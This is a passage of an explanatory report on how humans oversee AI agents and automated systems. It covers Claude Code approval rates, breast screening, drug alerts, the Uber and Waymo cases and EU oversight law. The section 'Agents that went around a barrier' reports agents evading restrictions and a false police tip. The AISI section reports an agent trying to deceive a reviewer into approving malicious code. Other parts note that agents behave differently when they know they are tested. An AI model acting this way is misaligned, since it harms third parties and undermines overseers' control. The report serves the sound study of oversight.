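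It is still unproven that earlier handoffs would have helped, because workers chose which chats to take over unprompted and may have picked the ones they could fix. Alibaba could test this by making the frustration monitor more sensitive for a random half of its workers. A more sensitive monitor would also raise more false alarms, and each would take a worker's attention from the other customers who had gained from the agent.

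Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider giving supervision to dedicated staff, who might notice trouble sooner. But these workers would deal all day with customers the agent had already annoyed, and would gradually get out of practice at handling ordinary requests. The experiment tested only a mixed role, in which workers both supervised the agent and handled ordinary requests.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

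Taobao's workers took over a conversation and finished it, while most users of coding agents only allow or refuse what the agent proposes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

This contrast suggests that users don't approve everything out of habit. A plan appears at a natural pause and describes the work in words, and users are asked to change it if they wish. Permission prompts appear dozens or hundreds of times, often as commands in the middle of a project. But more rejections don't necessarily mean that users catch more harm, because sending back an unwanted design counts as a rejection just as refusing a dangerous command does. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to use the first draft to start a discussion.

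The 97% also leaves out many actions that no longer produce a prompt. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In both cases, users had in effect approved actions before seeing them.

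### Why the harm figures are not causal

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent caused harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database through an action the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was 2.4% in flagged sessions where a classifier checked the actions.

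The first problem is that users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the classifier for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions involve more dangerous work, and their results might have been even worse with the classifier.

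The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so the figures can't give the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose that in every 10,000 sessions of each kind, 20 contain serious harm and the safety systems flag all 20. If they also flag 300 harmless manual sessions and 800 harmless automated ones, harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions (20 of 320) and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones (20 of 820). These match the published percentages, even though both modes have the same rate of serious harm in this example.

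The bias could also favour manual approval. Automated sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. Many users with manual approval have rules that skip the prompt, so they may never have been asked to approve some of the harmful actions in their sessions. The figures still point in the same direction as the experiment with 1,053 testers, which avoids these problems but used planted commands.

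A better comparison is possible because the classifier became the default on August 14, 2026, but business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to turn it on. Anthropic could count serious harms in all sessions before and after that date, then compare the change on Enterprise with the change on plans where the default switched. The result would depend much less on which users prefer which mode.

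### From approving to interrupting

Users also take decisions back by interrupting the agent. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

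Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may well be right, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to add technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these interruptions steered the work, and the data don't show how many came in time to prevent harm.

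Someone has to be present to watch an agent work. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions in parallel and checking on them when needed. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and in the morning there were three sets of code changes to review. Handing off at the end of the task works here because nobody has used the code yet and the reviewer can still reject it. The same engineer switches back to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code, and a manager at another company has blocked the agent from sending messages on its own. Both have kept early handoffs for actions that reach other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples show what is possible but may not be typical.

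Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is more encouraging than the benchmark results, in which agents rarely asked for missing details. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments.

People appear to oversee agents less on harder tasks. Some human involvement was found in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's public API, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the data sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, but some companies may also have people review the agent's work in ways Anthropic can't see.

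### Agents that went around a barrier

None of these figures include cases where an agent should have handed off and didn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some. The company reviewed what Claude models had done on real systems and sorted the unintended actions into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
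- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the impact minimal. In the last two groups, the agent ran into a restriction, which would have been a good moment to ask someone, but found a way past it instead. The agents in ImpasseBench made similar attempts when they had no escalation tool. No agent handed off to a person, so people had to find these cases afterwards.

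In July 2026, a Claude model running a test on randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. These restrictions limit what the agent can do without depending on a handoff.

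A list of cases doesn't show how often agents ignore restrictions, because nobody has counted how often the same models met a similar restriction and stopped. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) comes closer to measuring this for six models. It compares how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six models did better in real use.

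Agents' beliefs about a test may be part of the reason. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their results, but telling them what the evaluation was testing did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. Experiments on models may therefore overstate how often agents fail to stop in practice, though this depends on how closely real situations resemble the tests.

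### Breast screening

Unlike the data on coding agents, the evidence from medicine includes a randomized trial that followed people long enough to find out what the system had missed. The MASAI trial, in Sweden's breast-screening programme, tested software that gives each set of X-rays a score from 1 to 10. Normally two radiologists read every set. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read sets with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the score was the trigger for involving a second person.

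*Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the results, including the final ones. The analysis of cancers found at screening covered 105,934 women.

| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

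Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Reading 100 examinations twice each takes 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 in 100 examinations went to a second reader.

The second row matters most for judging the trigger, because if the software had wrongly sent many cancers to a single reader who then missed them, more would have come to light between screenings. The trial showed that the rate of these cancers was no more than a preset margin above the rate with two readers. It was 12% lower, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the AI prevented these cancers.

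The trial found more cancers, but it did not measure whether this reduced deaths or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused illness (overdiagnosis). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the gain looks real because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

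It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the trigger. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software supported the radiologists' decisions as well as sorting the examinations. In the laboratory, radiologists did much worse when an AI suggestion was wrong, but wrong suggestions were common there. The trial's result suggests that in ordinary screening, the benefit of good advice outweighed any such harm.

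The trigger still fails to flag many cancers that appear after screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied two versions of the software to past examinations. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared later. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% but did not change the second. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the later cancers would have gone to only one reader, though a second reader might also have missed them.

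Another design can send a case for further human review when the AI's result differs from the human reviewers' conclusions. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, a panel discussed the case even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found that this worked better than conventional reading. The design keeps the radiologists' judgment independent but adds to their work.

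These systems have a much easier job than an agent. The software only scores an image, which doesn't change while it waits for a reader, and a specialist reads every examination whatever the score. An agent's work is more varied, each step can alter the next, and the person who receives a handoff may never have seen a similar case. MASAI shows that sorting cases by risk can save reviewers much of their time without more misses, but it doesn't show that a coding agent's confidence would sort cases as well.

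### Overridden alerts

Safety alerts for prescriptions resemble permission prompts more closely. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

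Whether a high override rate is bad depends on the alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

We would learn much more about Claude Code from a similar audit than from the 97% approval rate. Experts could sample approved commands of each type and judge which ones the user should have refused. If most bad approvals involved one type, such as commands that run a downloaded script, Anthropic could change only the approval prompt for that type.

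Poor alerts can also give clinicians good reason to ignore them. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an independent test in which a sepsis model already in use at hospitals had an AUROC of only 0.63. Careful doctors will override many alerts from a model this weak, and requiring them to respond to each one would mostly take up their time.

A prescription alert flags an action the doctor has proposed, so the doctor already knows the patient and the reason for the order. A Claude Code user, by contrast, has to work out why the agent proposed a command before judging it.

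### Comparing the settings

| Handoff | How often | How early | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% of the agent's chats | After about three exchanges | A worker with other chats open |
| Frustrated Taobao customer | 9% of the agent's chats | After about seven exchanges | A worker with other chats open |
| Claude Code permission prompt | Dozens or hundreds a day | Before the action | The user, often mid-project |
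| Interruption of Claude Code | 5% to 9% of turns | After the work has begun | The user, if watching |
| Mammogram with the top score | About 12% of examinations | Before any decision on the patient | A second radiologist |

The settings differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of any one feature. Comparisons within a setting are more useful because the people stay the same. Taobao's workers received both technical and emotional escalations, so a lack of skill alone can't explain why quality held up only in the technical ones. Claude Code's users review both plans and commands, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their tendency to approve commands. In both cases, people contributed more when the handoff came early in the work. The content of the handoffs also differed, so a trial would need to change only the timing.

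How often an agent hands off doesn't have a consistent effect either. Taobao handed off almost two thirds of the agent's chats and most of those chats went well, whereas Claude Code's testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session. A Taobao worker who took over had to act because a customer was waiting for an answer. A permission prompt lets the work continue after one keystroke, even if the user hasn't understood it.

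Researchers also looked for harm over different lengths of time. MASAI counted cancers found between screenings, including those in women whose examinations had no second reader. Taobao counted customers who came back within a week. Anthropic graded what happened during a session, but a leaked access token or a missing backup may cause harm weeks later. To count such harms, a company would have to take a random sample of all sessions, not just the flagged ones, and check whether anyone later had to reverse or repair the agent's work.

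## Cases and laws: when a handoff moves responsibility

Someone who takes over from an automated system can be held responsible for a failure they had little chance of preventing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built it.

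### How an operator comes to absorb blame

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank operators used to estimate it stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline, although managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired for weeks.

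Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall. The aircraft's angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

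The argument has four steps:

1. Designers, managers and operators share control over what an automated system does.
2. The operator has to deal with the cases the automation can't handle, often at short notice and with skills that have faded.
3. Rules and investigations tend to treat the automation as sound if it worked as designed. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not a real pilot can use that time.
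4. The operator is then the only place left to find a fault, and gets more of the blame than their share of control justifies.

The third step doesn't always hold. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software before the press reported the story. Elish also chose accidents that illustrate the idea and did not count how often operators are blamed unfairly. Elish acknowledges that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, so the dispute there is about how much blame they deserved.

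Holding a particular person responsible can also reduce risk. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. A reviewer who expects to answer for a bad approval has a reason to read the request, and a manager who is responsible for the system has a reason to pay for a better one. If no particular person is responsible, everyone can leave the checking to someone else.

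But an incentive works only on someone who can change the outcome. Suppose a clearer approval screen costs 5,000 to build and would prevent eight harms of 1,000 each. A company that bears the full loss of 8,000 will build the screen. If reviewers take most of the blame and the company bears only a quarter of the loss, the screen would save the company only 2,000, so the company has no financial reason to build it. The reviewers would benefit from the screen but can't build it. The case for naming a responsible person is therefore strongest when that person controls design, staffing and the decision to launch.

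### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

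| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
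| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Takes the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and the operator got no alert during it. When the alert came, the car was less than four metres from the woman, too close for the handoff to help.

Someone watching the road would have had much more time to react. At 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 51 metres to stop. The car covered that distance in about 2.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But this operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

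The operator had full authority over the car, and enough time and information to act if she kept watching. Uber had made her less likely to keep watching. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and, even if the driver did nothing, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

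The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The board's chairman, quoted in TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, called the operator's and the software's failures symptoms of a deeper problem at the company. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that investigators recognised that operators inevitably lose vigilance on such a repetitive route, but still named the operator as the cause.

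Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber reportedly settled with the victim's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

The Tempe crash therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. The operator could have prevented the death, so she was not blamed for something beyond her control. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching, and it was better able to prevent the consequences than any one operator was.

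### A wrong answer to a driverless car

Waymo's driverless cars can send questions to a remote assistant in uncertain situations. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it has never used remote driving to perform driving tasks, so the software remains the driver.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

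This handoff met most of the conditions for preventing harm. The trigger fired on the right case, the car was already stationary, and the answer determined what happened next. It failed because the assistant got the answer wrong. If the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, the handoff caused the violation.

However, the car might not have stayed. Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covers similar incidents in autumn 2025. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes them to software that drove on because it had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus, and does not mention remote assistants. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by mid-November, two months before the assistant's wrong answer.

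NTSB has not published what the assistant could see or how long the answer took, and it has not yet determined the cause. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when it is at least 99.9% sure that it may pass, and one person's "No" is unlikely to justify that much confidence. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car contradicts its own decision to stop, so that one assistant's mistake might not be enough to make the car pass.

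Waymo was among seven companies that assured a US senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt that assurance. However, asking remote assistants for advice is of little use if the car overrules them too readily.

Regulators have so far directed their questions at the company. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported violations came after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Press coverage showed some of the pattern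 Elish describes. Two days after the preliminary account appeared, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although investigators had not determined a cause.

### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing an agent that proposed a malicious change to software maintained by people outside the institute. The agent tried to deceive the person who had to approve the change, but the reviewer refused. This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes agents that took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

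The reviewer had advantages that the operator in Tempe and the assistant in Austin lacked or may have lacked. The reviewer could inspect the proposed change, and someone who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The change would not become part of the software without approval. The reviewer also had the authority to reject it and, unlike a developer who wants a coding agent to keep working, had no stake in whether the agent finished its task.

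AISI found no real-world harm and accepts that its own choices contributed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and its security team noticed the activity only afterwards. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. An agent that can approach many reviewers needs only one of them to approve. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of refusing and decides independently, an agent that tries ten has an 89% chance of at least one approval.

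### What case reports leave out

Cases can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they rarely show how often handoffs work, because investigations usually begin after something goes wrong. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its automated test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In one of them, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. If the operator had avoided both cars, the takeover would not have been listed.

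Companies could supply the missing figures, but all seven that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote assistants help their cars. One wrong "No" in a year would be an excellent record if Waymo's assistants answered 100,000 questions about school buses, but a poor one if they answered 20.

Successes can also stay hidden. AISI discovered what its agent had done because unusual data transfers set off a security alert. Without that alert, the refusal might have looked like any other rejected change.

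It is also hard to know what would have happened without the handoff, for example if the assistant in the Austin encounter had not answered. Case reports are therefore more useful for choosing what to measure than for estimating how much handoffs reduce risk.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law tries to set the conditions for oversight in advance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

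- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

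The Act therefore relies partly on the reviewer but also puts duties on designers and employers, which addresses part of Elish's concern. Its list resembles the conditions that Sterz and colleagues derived, especially causal power and knowledge of the situation. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because the Joint Research Centre's warning did not make professionals more selective.

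These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts or toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Even then, most coding agents will fall outside Article 14, because writing software is not a listed use.

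### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

An organisation can avoid these limits by involving a person, so it has a reason to add one who does very little. Under guidelines European regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated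 decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee make the final decision.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. UK organisations therefore have less to gain from adding a token reviewer when the decision is made, though the person who later hears a complaint could still be a token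 reviewer.

Neither test measures whether the reviewer reduces errors. Those professionals were free to depart from the model's recommendations and often did, so their involvement could well count as meaningful even though it did not protect applicants from the bad ones.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the US technology-policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

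Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

Even a weak reviewer can stop some harm, but whether this answers Green depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. Suppose an algorithm alone would wrongly refuse 100 people a benefit, a reviewer would correct 14 of those refusals, and the old manual process wrongly refused 50. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, the reviewer lowers the number of wrongful refusals from 100 to 86. If the agency replaces the manual process only because it is promised a reviewer, the number rises from 50 to 86. Green's second claim is hard to test because doing so requires knowing what agencies would have done under different rules.

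The first claim is easier to test, and the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. People did well in the bird-identification task and in Taobao's technical escalations, where conditions favoured them. This supports rules that require favourable conditions for review over rules that simply require a person. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), Johann Laux similarly proposes that institutions assume overseers are fallible and build in checks on them, as democracies do with officials. Green's main demand still stands, because an agency would need evidence that its own reviewers work under favourable conditions.

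### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues extend the criticism to AI agents. They argue that current agents wear down the attention, judgment and skill that oversight requires, while developers leave users almost entirely responsible for that oversight. Companies tell users to check the agent's work but give them few of the tools they need to do it. Users also want to finish their own work quickly, which conflicts with the expectation that they slow down to guard against the agent's mistakes.

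This could become self-reinforcing. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If a developer trains the agent using approval as a sign of success, the agent will learn to produce more plans like these, which users will check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in deployed agents.

Some of their proposals are for developers. Before a consequential step, an agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. It could also group related actions so the user reviews a complete piece of work, and leave checks that need no judgment to software. Other proposals are for employers, who could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the task without AI. Employers should also remove output targets that punish careful review, and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits from approval.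 That last proposal is hard to apply to coding agents, because the user who reviews the work is usually also the person who wants it done.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine's user judges results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan that is still running. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can mislead and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Both arguments are plausible, but much of the supporting evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Nobody has yet shown that the proposals, used together, make people better at catching agents' mistakes.

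### Signs that a handoff is nominal

An outsider can often tell whether a reviewer's role is real before an accident happens. A near-total approval rate is the easiest sign to see, but it proves little alone, since even a perfect reviewer may approve almost everything. A trend is more informative. If refusals become rarer while audits find as many errors as before, the reviewer is probably deferring to the agent.

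Very short review times are harder to explain away. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 48 seconds to read a 200-word plan, so if half the approvals of such plans take less than five seconds, reviewers are leaving most of the text in those plans unread. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months with the help of an automated system. Cigna disputed the account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while approval rates stay constant, and whether it rises when the agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to leave a screen open so that their reviews appear longer.

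A reviewer may also have no real power to refuse. To find out, an auditor can follow a sample of refusals and see whether the action stopped, whether a manager reversed the decision, and whether the agent resubmitted the request until someone accepted it. The auditor should also check what happens when nobody answers, and whether reviewers who often refuse requests miss their productivity targets.

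If the organisation keeps no record of refusals, nobody can make these checks. A useful record includes what the reviewer saw, how long they took, what they decided and why, and what happened next. Someone also has to act on the record. A camera inside the car in Tempe recorded the operator looking down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash.
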